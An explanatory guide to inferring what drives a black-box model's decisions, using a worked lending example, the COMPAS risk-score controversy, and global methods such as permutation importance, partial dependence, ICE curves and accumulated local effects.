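# Working out what drives a black-box model's decisions from its inputs and outputs

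## What inputs and outputs can show about a model

A black-box model is one whose outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they cannot read, either because someone keeps them secret or because they are too complex to follow. Lenders use such models to score applicants, and American judges deciding bail and parole consult COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) separates secrecy from complexity, and a model can have either without the other. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, but judging by its documentation, people could probably follow it if its owner published it. A deep neural network, with millions of adjustable numbers arranged in layers, is opaque even to the engineers who trained it.

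People who cannot look inside a model can still study its inputs and outputs. An input is one piece of information the model receives about a case, such as an applicant's income; the usual term in machine-learning papers is "feature". The output is what the model returns, such as a score or a yes or no. A driver is an input whose change alters the output, alone or in combination with other inputs. Finding a trained model's drivers by analysing its behaviour gives a "post-hoc explanation".

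### A lender's hidden formula

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a formula that nobody outside the company can see:

score = 20 + 30·I + 10·D + 20·I·D

Here I is 1 for an applicant with high income and 0 for anyone else, and D is 1 for an applicant with low debt and 0 for anyone else. The model also receives the applicant's length of residence, R, and ignores it. The lender approves every applicant who scores 45 or more. That leaves four possible scores:

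| Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (I = 0) | High (D = 0) | 20 | Refused |
| Low (I = 0) | Low (D = 1) | 30 | Refused |
| High (I = 1) | High (D = 0) | 50 | Approved |
| High (I = 1) | Low (D = 1) | 80 | Approved |

The last term of the formula is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input varies with the value of another. Low debt adds 10 points for an applicant with low income (from 20 to 30) and 30 points for an applicant with high income (from 50 to 80). Low debt therefore has no single value in points, and the 20 points in the last term belong to neither input by itself. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) uses a borrowed, more everyday example, in which someone will call a creature a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. That judgement could be described as depending wholly on the legs, wholly on the wings,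 or weakly on both. A method that gives each input one number has to pick one of these descriptions, though none is quite right.

Which inputs count as drivers also depends on which output one observes. Income and debt both drive the score, but only income drives the decision. A change in debt moves an applicant's score between 20 and 30 or between 50 and 80, and neither move crosses the cutoff of 45. An observer who sees only approvals and refusals will therefore conclude that debt makes no difference, which is true of the decision but not of the score.

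### Four questions inside one "why"

The applicant with low income and low debt scores 30 points, and the lender refuses her. When she asks why, she could want any of four things.

- What does the model use overall? Income and debt for the score, income alone for the decision, length of residence for neither.
- What produced this decision? Her low income kept her below the threshold. Her low debt counted in her favour and raised her from 20 to 30, which still left her 15 points short.
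- What change would alter it? High income would take her to 80 and an approval. No change to her debt or her length of residence would help.
- Was it right? The formula cannot answer this. It depends on whether she would have repaid the loan, and on whether the lender ought to judge people this way at all.

A global explanation describes what a model uses across many cases, while a local explanation accounts for one decision. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) treats the two as separate technical problems, and people who use one kind of explanation as if it were the other soon make mistakes. "Low debt adds 10 points" is exactly true of the refused applicant and of everyone else with low income, but for applicants with high income, low debt adds 30 points. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn generally that a local explanation can be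 accurate for similar cases and misleading for others, and that the person who receives it seldom learns where it stops being accurate.

People can also easily confuse what produced a result with what would change it. The applicant with high income and low debt scores 80. Without the low debt she would score 50, so it accounts for 30 of her points, but she would still get the loan. An explanation that lists debt as a large contributor to her score is correct, even though taking on more debt would not change the loan decision.

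Whether a model's output is right is the question most separate from the others. Critics of post-hoc methods point out that an account of how a model reached its output does not show that anyone should accept the output. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes their case and then responds to it. The critics' point applies even to a perfect account. The four lines of the table describe the lender's model completely, but they don't show whether high earners in fact repay.

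### What observation leaves open

Observers rarely see every combination of inputs. Suppose a consumer group has collected three scores: 20 for an applicant with low income and high debt, 30 for one with low income and low debt, and 50 for one with high income and high debt. The lender's real formula fits all three, but so does a simpler one with no interaction, 20 + 30·I + 10·D, where I is 1 for high income and D is 1 for low debt. The two formulas disagree only about applicants with high income and low debt, who get 60 from the simpler formula and 80 from the real one. Seeing the score of one such applicant would show which of the two is right, but not whether the model uses length of residence (R). To show that the model ignores R, the group would have to vary R within every combination of income and debt, because a model could ignore it for three of the combinations and use it in the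 fourth.

Trying every possible input still leaves another kind of uncertainty, about how the model computes its outputs. A program that evaluates the lender's formula and one that looks up the score in a stored table return the same number for every applicant. In the terms that *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) takes from Pylyshyn, inputs and outputs can establish only that two systems are weakly equivalent, meaning that they compute the same input–output function. Strongly equivalent systems also share the algorithm and the functional architecture.

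*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares two small networks. One has four noisy units that feed signals back to each other, and the other is a chain in which signals only run forward. At the moment the response is read, both networks produce the same outputs with exactly the same probabilities for every input, so an experimenter can't tell them apart with any number of such trials. But φ, a measure of how far a network operates as an integrated whole, is 0.28 bits for the feedback network and zero for the chain. Recording from a single unit inside the network distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

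Untried inputs are a much bigger obstacle to finding what drives a decision than hidden mechanisms are. Drivers are defined only in terms of inputs and outputs, so two models that agree on every possible case have the same drivers, even if they work differently inside. Someone who can't see the mechanism can't say how the model gets from inputs to outputs (for example, "it first checks income, then debt"). But someone who leaves inputs untried can miss a driver altogether, or mistake an irrelevant input for one.

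### Reading the internals, or building a readable model

One of the two ways researchers can avoid guessing from the outside is to examine the model's internals. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as work that tries to identify how a network's individual components work together to generate its predictions. This requires access that a loan applicant or an outside auditor does not usually have, and partial access may not be enough. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, when the experimenter leaves one unit of a four-unit network unrecorded, networks whose φ differs by as much as 1.13 bits yield identical data.

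The other way is to build a model that people can read from the start, such as a short list of rules. Rudin made the best-known argument for using such models in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Her central point is that an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be a readable version of it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation of a model too complex to read must therefore differ from it somewhere. If the explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are has little reason to trust it in any case.

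Close agreement with a model's outputs doesn't show that an explanation is right either, because a mimic can reach the same outputs from different inputs. In Rudin's example, ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so the fitted model could use race even if COMPAS used only the other two. Rudin thinks it "entirely possible" that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations, though she does not claim to have shown it. As in the consumer group's case, both accounts closely fit the records, but they differ on whether two people who differed only in race would get the same score.

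Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate than a black box when the data are structured and the inputs are meaningful, though many people assume otherwise. Her evidence includes a list of three rules, based on age, sex and the number of past offences, that has error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1% in performance, while being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data led to significant improvements. She suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no black box should be used where a readable model performs equally well.

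Later work supports her on accuracy for tabular data, with small exceptions. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes generalised additive models, which add up one curve per input, as still competitive with neural networks on such data, particularly on small datasets. *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network designed to be readable, matches XGBoost, a strong black-box method built from many decision trees, on two datasets and does slightly worse on three others. The claim that such models are readable is less secure. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that some supposedly transparent additive models learn curves so jagged that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* had already argued that deep decision trees and unwieldy rule lists may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

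Hatherley and colleagues give the main reply to Rudin. They accept that post-hoc explanations are only approximate but deny that this makes them useless. Scientists learn from idealised models that are strictly false, and patients rely on doctors whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a diagnosis. Users can gain a functional understanding, meaning a grasp of how the system behaves. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would respond to changed inputs. They also cite a study by Senoner and coauthors in which teams of radiologists and AI identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with highlighted X-ray regions than with the black box alone. But they acknowledge that in other studies explanations left such teams worse off, so the benefit depends on conditions that nobody has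 identified yet.

The argument that explanations must be wrong is strongest against a simple imitation of a whole complex model. It is weaker against a narrow local claim such as "With high income you would have been approved", which is completely true of the refused applicant even though it describes only a small part of the formula. The argument doesn't apply to a model that is merely secret, like the lender's, because an outsider could recover its four scores exactly by submitting enough cases. Only people with the power to replace the model can use Rudin's remedy, which excludes the applicant and usually the auditor.

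*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) raises an objection that is harder to answer. Someone who disputes the output of LIME or SHAP, two common methods for explaining single decisions, is disputing an approximation of the model rather than the model itself. A counterfactual test avoids this problem because it changes one factor named in advance and compares the model's own outputs.

### Where the field came from

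The study of systems through their inputs and outputs is older than machine learning. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* used the term "Black Box theory" for the study of systems that an observer cannot fully inspect. By 1996, Craven and colleagues had developed Trepan, a program that queried a neural network and built a decision tree to imitate it. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme on explainable AI in 2016 and, according to the programme's toolkit site, XAITK, ran it from 2017 to 2021. In his briefing slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) listed questions that users want to ask a system, including "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?". Experimenting on a model as a black box was only one of three strategies in the plan that Gunning and Aha describe in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence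 Program*. The others were to make deep networks learn explainable features and to build readable models. Afroogh and colleagues nevertheless credit the programme with bringing post-hoc methods into the mainstream, while readable models received less attention. DARPA's graph showing accuracy falling as explainability rises may have contributed to this shift. Rudin complained that the graph was not based on data, and Gunning labelled its explainability scale "notional" in his slides.

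Guidotti and colleagues describe the common procedure in this work as reverse engineering, because the investigator can observe only the black box's inputs and outputs. The investigator submits test cases, records the label the black box gives each one, and trains a readable model on those labels instead of on the true outcomes. The readable model's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the black box's answers, not how accurately it predicts the true outcomes, so a faithful copy of a lending model that approves bad loans will approve them too. Their survey leaves out two complications because they found too little written about them. The investigator may have only a fixed set of past decisions and be unable to query the model freely, and may not know all the inputs the model receives.

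## Getting the data: past records, queries and hidden inputs

An investigator has five things to do before analysing anything.

1. Fix the question. "Does length of residence affect this lender's decisions?" names one input and one output (the decision, not the score). "How does the lender decide?" names no input, and someone who starts there can't tell which data to collect or when to stop.
2. List every input the model may receive, including those that nobody outside can observe. Application forms, manuals and interviews with staff are good places to look.
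3. Establish the access available: whether outsiders can submit cases, how many, and whether the model returns a score or only a yes or no.
4. Collect cases, with the value of every listed input and the raw output for each.
5. Record the model's version, its settings and the date beside every output, since nobody may be able to reconstruct them later.

In *Algorithmic Accountability* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2014), the journalism researcher Nick Diakopoulos presents reverse engineering as a reporting method. The reporter picks an algorithm whose mistakes would matter to the public, samples its inputs and outputs, and looks for outputs that break an expectation, which may come from a statistical norm, a law or the company's own policy. For example, Google and Bing had said that they filtered pornography out of their search suggestions. Diakopoulos submitted 110 sex-related words, noted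 which ones returned nothing, and then put "child" in front of them to see whether the output changed. Some illegal material still got through. He also urges reporters to interview designers, who know about business rules and past changes that a reporter could not work out from the outputs.

### Levels of access

The third step largely determines what the investigation can establish.

| Access | What the investigator can do | What it permits |
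|---|---|---|
| Past decisions only | Compare the cases that happened to arise | Finding patterns and ruling out some formulas, but not separating inputs that always vary together |
| A limited number of queries | Submit a few chosen cases | Answering one or two named questions about those cases |
| Free querying | Submit any case, as often as needed | Varying each input within every combination of the others, and checking whether outputs repeat |

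The lender's model receives three inputs with two values each (income, debt and length of residence), so there are eight possible applicants. A consumer group that can query the model without limit could submit all eight and learn everything about what drives its decisions. If the group has only two queries, it could submit the same applicant first as a long-term resident and then as a newcomer, and learn whether residence matters for that applicant. If it has only past decisions, it can study only the people who applied.

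Diakopoulos thinks reporters most often have a large set of outputs and little or no information about the inputs. When New York City ranked its teachers, for example, news organisations obtained the scores through a records request but not the data behind them.

Free querying has limits too, because changing one input can change others. *The Wall Street Journal* simulated visits to online shops from different places and found that distance to a rival's store explained about 90% of the pattern in Staples' prices. The reporters could choose the location, but they couldn't vary distance alone, because locations also differ in other ways, such as how wealthy the area is.

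In 2026, auditors' access still depends largely on what companies allow or the law requires. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) treats black-box access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and observe outputs, as the minimum for an audit. White-box access adds the model's parameters, source code and training procedures, and "outside-the-box" access adds context such as the training data. The access an auditor needs depends on the question. For instance, having the parameters helps an auditor check whether further training would strip out a language model's safeguards. External auditors can examine a system before its release only if the developer invites them or is legally required to give them access. Many applications run on another company's model, so an auditor may need access from both companies.

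Outsiders can also collect data donations, in which real users hand over what a system showed them, or run "sock puppets", which are simulated users. Diakopoulos prefers donated data because they are more realistic. But sock puppets have an advantage for finding what drives decisions, because the person running them chooses their inputs, while donations are past records in which the inputs are correlated.

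### Why past records mislead

Suppose the consumer group obtains the lender's records for 100 applicants, all with high debt. Half are long-term residents and half are newcomers. The lender still uses the same formula and the same cutoff of 45.

| Residence | High income (score 50) | Low income (score 20) | Average score | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 40 | 10 | 44 | 80% |
| Newcomer | 10 | 40 | 26 | 20% |

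The lender's formula doesn't contain residence, yet the long-term residents' average score is (40 × 50 + 10 × 20) / 50 = 44 and the newcomers' is (10 × 50 + 40 × 20) / 50 = 26. Anyone who looks only at residence and results will see this 18-point gap and a fourfold difference in approvals, and will probably conclude that the lender rewards long residence. But if the group could resubmit each of the 100 applicants with residence switched and everything else unchanged, no score would change.

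Residence here is a proxy, meaning that it is correlated with another factor, income, and either can appear to drive the scores. More data of the same kind would not help. With 100,000 applicants in the same proportions, the averages would still be 44 and 26, and the group would only be more confident in the wrong answer. The gap disappears when the group compares applicants with similar incomes, because high earners score 50 and low earners score 20 whether they are long-term residents or newcomers. The group can make this comparison only if the file includes income.

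A proxy can also be a real driver. Guidotti and colleagues describe a computer program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to screen applicants in the 1970s and 1980s. The program received no information about ethnicity, but it discriminated against ethnic minorities by lowering some applicants' chances because of their surnames and places of birth. Confirming that ethnicity was not an input would therefore not have ruled out discrimination.

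### Other traps in the data

**Inputs the investigator cannot see.** During the 2012 presidential campaign, ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, collected thousands of emails in which the Obama campaign had varied its message by recipient. ProPublica could not see what data the campaign held, so it also surveyed the recipients about themselves. Columbia Journalism Review reports that ProPublica said the campaign was targeting people by age in one example, but learned after the election that the campaign had used donation history, which correlated with age.

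The sign of a hidden input is that cases identical on every recorded input get different outputs. If income were missing from the lender's file, for example, some long-term residents with high debt would score 50 and others 20. But a hidden input that is perfectly correlated with a recorded one produces no such mismatches. The best remedy is to query the model, changing one input while holding the rest fixed. An investigator who can't do that should press for the list of inputs through documents and interviews, and should not report correlations as causes.

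**Selected samples.** Suppose the lender releases records only for the people it approved. They all have high income, and their scores are 50 or 80 depending on debt. Debt then looks like the only driver of the score. Income appears to play no part because it never varies in these records, even though it alone determines who gets a loan. An input that hardly varies and a file with fewer cases than the model scored are both signs of selection. The remedy is to obtain the refused cases too, count how many cases each filter removes, and check whether the result holds under a different filter.

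**The model may change during the study.** If the lender raises its cutoff from 45 to 55 in June, applicants with high income and high debt will pass in May and fail in July. An investigator who tested long-term residents in May and newcomers in July would wrongly attribute the difference to length of residence. A lasting change in the result for a resubmitted case suggests that the model has changed. Investigators can resubmit a small, fixed set of control cases at intervals and discard comparisons that span a change. For fast-changing systems, Columbia Journalism Review advises submitting all the inputs in parallel.

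Control cases also distinguish a change in the model from a change in the population. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a study of the COMPAS risk score in an American jail, calls for revalidating the score continually because institutions and offender populations change over time. If the population changes while the formula stays the same, average scores will drift but the control cases' scores will not.

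**Outputs that vary between identical queries.** A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose one acting as a loan officer approves an applicant in 70% of runs and ignores length of residence. An investigator who submits her once as a long-term resident and once as a newcomer will get two different answers 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3, doubled because either version can be the one rejected). Investigators can easily detect this variation by sending the identical query several times, and can account for it by repeating each version many times and comparing approval rates. Even with 100 runs of each, chance alone will often separate the two rates by several percentage points, and in about one comparison in 20 by 13 or more.

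Lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls this randomness, reduces the variation, but the investigator may then be studying a configuration that customers never use. Websites can also vary because their owners run experiments that show different versions to different visitors. Repeating a query from a single account may not reveal this, so investigators should repeat it from several.

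**Human decisions mixed with the model's.** In the example of the 100 applicants, a loan officer might review the refusals and approve five of the ten long-term residents with low income. Among low earners, the final approval rate would then be 50% for long-term residents and zero for newcomers. Separating applicants by income would no longer remove the gap, so residence would seem to influence the model when it had actually influenced the officer. This problem can be detected by looking for cases where the same model output led to different final decisions. The remedy is to collect the model's output and the final decision separately, and to analyse the model's output when the question is about the model.

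A judge who receives a secret risk score can ignore it, try to combine it with other information, or largely adopt it (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*). Someone who has only the rulings can't tell which of these the judge did.

Software can alter outputs in a similar way. When the reporter Michael Keller investigated which misspelled words the iPhone did not correct, he first used a programming interface that let him test a large dictionary quickly. An actual phone corrected some words that the interface left unchanged, so he had to simulate a person typing.

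### COMPAS: what two analyses inferred from the same records

The best-known attempt to infer what drives a model from past records concerns COMPAS, a secret risk score from the company Northpointe. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the newsroom used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

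ProPublica fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores of 6,172 of these defendants to predict who would score above "low". The model used race, sex, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and age in three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). It also used whether the defendant reoffended within two years, which was not available when COMPAS produced the score. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, other things being equal.

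The 45% figure depends on which defendant is used as the baseline. Under ProPublica's published coefficients, a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no later arrest has a 17.9% chance of a higher score. For a Black man who is otherwise the same, the chance is 25.9%, which is 45% greater. For two such men under 25, the chances are 44.6% and 56.4%, so the second is only 27% greater. "45% more likely" would therefore not describe every defendant even if the fitted model were a perfect copy of COMPAS.

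ProPublica's more famous finding was that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk but only 23% of white defendants. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company, now called equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias and appeals to "predictive parity", which means, roughly, that a high score should be right equally often for each group. In ProPublica's own counts, the scores nearly meet this standard, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with higher scores did reoffend. Both sides could therefore cite correct figures from the same table. But all of these figures compare scores with later arrests, so they cannot show which inputs produced the scores.

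Outsiders did not agree on what the inputs to COMPAS were. ProPublica's article *Machine Bias* says the scores were derived from 137 questions. Northpointe told the reporters that its formula included factors such as education and employment, but withheld the calculation. In equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 reply to a different study, the company objected that the risk assessment "has six inputs only" and that most of the 137 items assessed defendants' needs. Part of the disagreement may be about counting, because COMPAS combines groups of answers into subscales, and a subscale made from 12 answers can count as one input or as 12.

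To include later offences, ProPublica had to drop people without two years of follow-up, although their scores and ages were just as informative about how COMPAS worked. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) plotted the defendants by assessment date and found an important problem in the two-year files, which many researchers had already reused.

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) challenged how ProPublica had handled age. They began with COMPAS's published description, in which only age and age at first arrest can lower a score. A person with no criminal history who was first arrested at their current age should therefore have the lowest possible score for that age. If the data contain such a person at most ages, the bottom edge of a plot of scores against age will show the contribution of age alone. According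 to the developer's manual, this edge should be a straight line. In the Broward data it was a curve that was steeper at younger ages.

On their estimate of the violence score, an 18-year-old starts about 0.92 raw points (before COMPAS converts them to its scale of 1 to 10) above a 24-year-old with the same clean record, while the gap between people aged 41 and 47 is 0.24. ProPublica's model put the 18-year-old and the 24-year-old in the same band and so treated them as the same age. If the Black defendants in the youngest band were younger on average than the white ones, some of the effect of age would appear in the model as an effect of race.

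Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder with and without race. For the general score, the typical error of their best method was 0.521 without race and 0.506 with it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. That seems fair, though including race reduced the error by about 2 to 3% in all eight of their comparisons. Either a small direct effect of race or a hidden input that correlates with race would produce this result. The team had none of the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. They acknowledge that their hypotheses "cannot be verified" by anyone except the designers.

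Northpointe's response confirmed part of the reanalysis and weakened another part. The company said that the formula in its manual was an informal description and that the manual was no place to discuss transformations of the variables. Rudin and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that the score does depend nonlinearly on age. But they had also found that criminal history seemed to matter surprisingly little, and the company pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas they had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the relationship became somewhat clearer, so part of the weak effect may have come from measuring the wrong input.

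The reanalysis gives good reason to doubt ProPublica's inference that race itself raised the scores, but it does not establish that race has no influence. The COMPAS form includes a question about how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above minimum wage, and the answers could carry information about race into the score even without an input labelled "race". Northpointe says every agency using its instruments has full access to the variables and the scoring logic. If so, a county could have entered one defendant's answers twice, changing only the answer about work, and compared the two scores. ProPublica and Rudin's team had only the scores Broward County had already produced.

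## Describing the model as a whole

An investigator who can query a model freely, which ProPublica and Rudin's team could not do, can use global methods. These change inputs across many cases and summarize the results as one number per input, a curve, or a simple model that imitates the original. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) names permutation importance, partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects plots as the most popular of these methods.

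Suppose the consumer group submits all eight possible applicants to the lender's model. The scores are 20, 30, 50 and 80, each appearing twice. They average 45, and their variance (the average squared distance from 45) is 525. The group could read a list of eight scores, but it would need a summary for a model with 30 yes-or-no inputs, which has over a billion possible combinations.

### Permutation importance

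Permutation importance measures how much a model's error grows when one input stops carrying information. The investigator measures the model's error on cases with known outcomes, shuffles only that input's values among the cases, and measures the error again. Breiman developed the method in 2001 for random forests, which combine many decision trees, and Fisher, Rudin and Dominici later extended it to any model.

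importance of an input = average error after shuffling it − average error before

Suppose 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners would repay a loan. The lender approves exactly the high earners, so it is right about 80% of applicants. Once the group shuffles income, the decisions are unrelated to applicants' real incomes and are right half the time on average. Income therefore has an importance of 30 percentage points. Debt and residence have none, since neither changes a decision.

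This version measures how much an input improves the model's accuracy, which can differ from how much it drives the output. If half of the high earners and half of the low earners repaid, the lender would be right 50% of the time both before and after the shuffle. Income would then have zero importance even though it determined every decision.

An investigator who is looking for drivers, or who doesn't know which applicants repaid, can measure the change in output instead.

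importance of an input = average of (output after shuffling it − original output)²

On average, shuffling income gives half of the eight applicants a different income. This changes the score by 30 points for those with high debt and by 50 for those with low debt, so the importance of income is ½ × (30² + 50²) / 2 = 850. The same calculation gives ½ × (10² + 30²) / 2 = 250 for debt and 0 for residence. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two formulas agree if the error is squared and the model predicts perfectly. Measuring the change in output treats the model's own outputs as the truth, which makes any model a perfect predictor.

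These numbers rank the inputs, but they are not shares of the score. Income looks 3.4 times as important as debt when the changes are squared, but twice as important when they are not (an average change of 20 points against 10). Halving the squared figures puts them on the same scale as the variance and gives 425 and 125. These add up to 550, which is 25 more than the total variance of 525, because the interaction between income and debt is counted towards both inputs.

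When shuffling fails, the usual cause is correlated inputs. Shuffling one of them can produce cases that could not exist, such as Borgonovo and colleagues' examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The model still has to return an output for these cases, and that output may bear no relation to how it treats real ones. Shuffling does deal well with the proxy in the lender's records. Shuffling residence among the 100 applicants changes no score, so its importance is zero.

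The distortion can be very large. Borgonovo and colleagues trained a linear regression with interaction terms to predict house prices in Boston. When they shuffled each input's values freely, the share of land zoned for large plots ranked as the most important input, with an importance of about 220, even though the variance of the prices was only about 84. When they allowed only values that were plausible given the other inputs, its importance fell to about 0.72, and tax rates and access to highways ranked highest. Free shuffling distorted the results much less for a random forest trained on the same data. But in the simulations in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), free shuffling overstated the importance of correlated inputs most in random forests, so choosing a particular type of model does not reliably prevent the distortion.

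Restricting the shuffle also makes it measure only what an input adds beyond the others. Among the 100 applicants, who all have high debt, shuffling income freely gives an importance of ½ × 30² = 450. Shuffling it only among people with the same length of residence gives 288, because fewer applicants end up with a different income. If every long-term resident had a high income and every newcomer a low one, the restricted shuffle would change no one's income and give it an importance of zero, although income alone decides these applicants' scores. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that the two kinds of measure often give drastically different results when inputs are highly correlated. Free shuffling is better for finding what drives decisions, as long as the shuffled cases are plausible.

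If an outsider without query access trains a model on the lender's past decisions and shuffles that model's inputs, the result describes the outsider's model rather than the lender's. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, shows that models that perform about equally well can rely on the same input to very different degrees.

### Partial dependence

An importance of 850 doesn't reveal whether high income raises the score or lowers it. Partial dependence does. The investigator sets one input to the same value in every case, leaves the other inputs as they are, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for each value of interest. If f is the model and v the chosen value, the formula for n cases is:

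PD(v) = [f(v, rest of case 1) + … + f(v, rest of case n)] / n

When the group gives all eight applicants a low income, their average score is (20 + 30) / 2 = 25. When it gives them all a high income, the average is (50 + 80) / 2 = 65. Moving everyone from high to low debt raises the average from 35 to 55, and changing their length of residence leaves it at 45.

The averages depend on who is in the sample as well as on the model. If 90% of applicants had high debt, the partial dependence of income would run from 21 to 53, a rise of 32 points instead of 40, even with the same formula. Investigators should therefore say which population they averaged over.

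Averaging can also hide a strong driver. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) simulated 1,000 cases in which one input lowered the outcome by 5 per unit when a second input was negative and raised it by the same amount otherwise. They trained a model on these cases and plotted its partial dependence on the first input. The line was almost flat, as if the input had no effect.

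Setting an input to every possible value creates impossible cases for the same reason that shuffling does. Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke (2025) point out in *FINCH* that changing the month but not the season in bicycle hire data produces a July in winter. They also cite Xin and coauthors, who found that people can manipulate plots made this way to conceal discrimination. A model could treat real applicants unfairly but return harmless outputs for impossible ones, and including those outputs in the average would make the unfairness look smaller.

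Kleinau and colleagues suggest averaging only over real cases, without changing any. This rules out impossible combinations, but a feature can again appear to matter just because it is correlated with one the model uses. For the 100 applicants, the method would again give averages of 44 for long-term residents and 26 for newcomers, whereas partial dependence gives 35 for both. Their tool lets users narrow the comparison to similar cases. Narrowing it to one income level would remove the gap, but users would first have to suspect that income explained it.

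### Individual conditional expectation curves

Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which Goldstein and colleagues introduced, show the same changes without the averaging. For each case, the investigator varies one input, holds the rest fixed and draws the outputs as a separate line:

ICE curve of case i = f(v, rest of case i), drawn for every v

The partial dependence curve is the average of these lines. For the lender, the lines for income come in two kinds:

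| | Low income | High income | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with high debt | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| Applicants with low debt | 30 | 80 | +50 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 25 | 65 | +40 |

Income adds 30 points for some applicants and 50 for others. No applicant gains the 40 points shown by partial dependence. If income didn't interact with any other input, the applicants' lines would be parallel. Lines that start at different heights are hard to compare by eye, so Goldstein and colleagues also draw a centred version, which subtracts each line's starting value. Here, the centred lines would all start at zero and end at either 30 or 50.

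The lines show that an interaction exists but not which other input is involved. To find out, the investigator can colour the lines by the value of a second input and see whether the colours separate. Goldstein and colleagues did this with a random forest trained on Boston house prices. The partial dependence of price on the age of an area's homes was nearly flat, but the individual lines diverged by up to about 14% of the range of prices. Colouring the lines by number of rooms showed that greater age tended to raise the predicted price in areas where homes had more rooms than the median and lower it in the others.

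With hundreds of cases, an ICE plot becomes cluttered, and a third or fourth interacting input is hard to spot by colour. Kleinau and colleagues describe a method, REPID, that uses a decision tree to sort the lines into groups of similar shape and labels each group by the inputs that define it. ICE curves also include predictions for impossible cases, as partial dependence does, but the investigator can at least mark each case's real value on its line and distrust the parts far from it.

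### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) reduce the number of impossible cases by changing each case only slightly. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) divides an input's range into intervals. For each case in an interval, the investigator moves the input to the interval's upper edge, then to its lower edge, and records the difference between the two outputs. The curve is the running total of the average difference in each interval, from the lowest interval to the highest.

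ALE(v) = sum, over all intervals up to v, of the average of [f(upper edge, rest of case) − f(lower edge, rest of case)]

Each of the lender's inputs has only two values, and therefore one interval, so ALE gives the same 40 points for income and 20 for debt as partial dependence. The methods differ for numerical inputs. Suppose a second lender's model takes an applicant's age and years in work, and gives 10 points plus 2 for each year in work. It returns 0 for applicants who would have had to start work before age 16, which never happened in its training data. The investigator has three applicants, aged 28, 38 and 48, with 5, 15 and 25 years in work respectively.

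| Years in work | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence (average score) | 10 | 30 | 33 | 23 |
| ALE (points gained since 0) | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |

Partial dependence at 30 years of experience includes an impossible case, a 28-year-old who has worked for 30 years. The zeros for her and the 38-year-old pull the average down, so the plot wrongly suggests that a long career counts against an applicant. ALE moves the 28-year-old only to 0 and 10 years, the 38-year-old to 10 and 20, and the 48-year-old to 20 and 30. These combinations are all possible, and the score rises by 20 points in each case, so the curve correctly rises by 2 points a year.

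Apley found the same pattern in simulations with two inputs that were almost equal in every case. Over 50 repetitions with a neural network, the ALE curves were close to the truth every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to use. ALE also needs fewer queries. It takes two per case regardless of the number of intervals, while partial dependence takes one per case for every value plotted, so a partial dependence plot with 50 values needs 25 times as many queries as ALE. However, the two methods gave nearly identical plots when Apley applied them to census records for 30,162 people.

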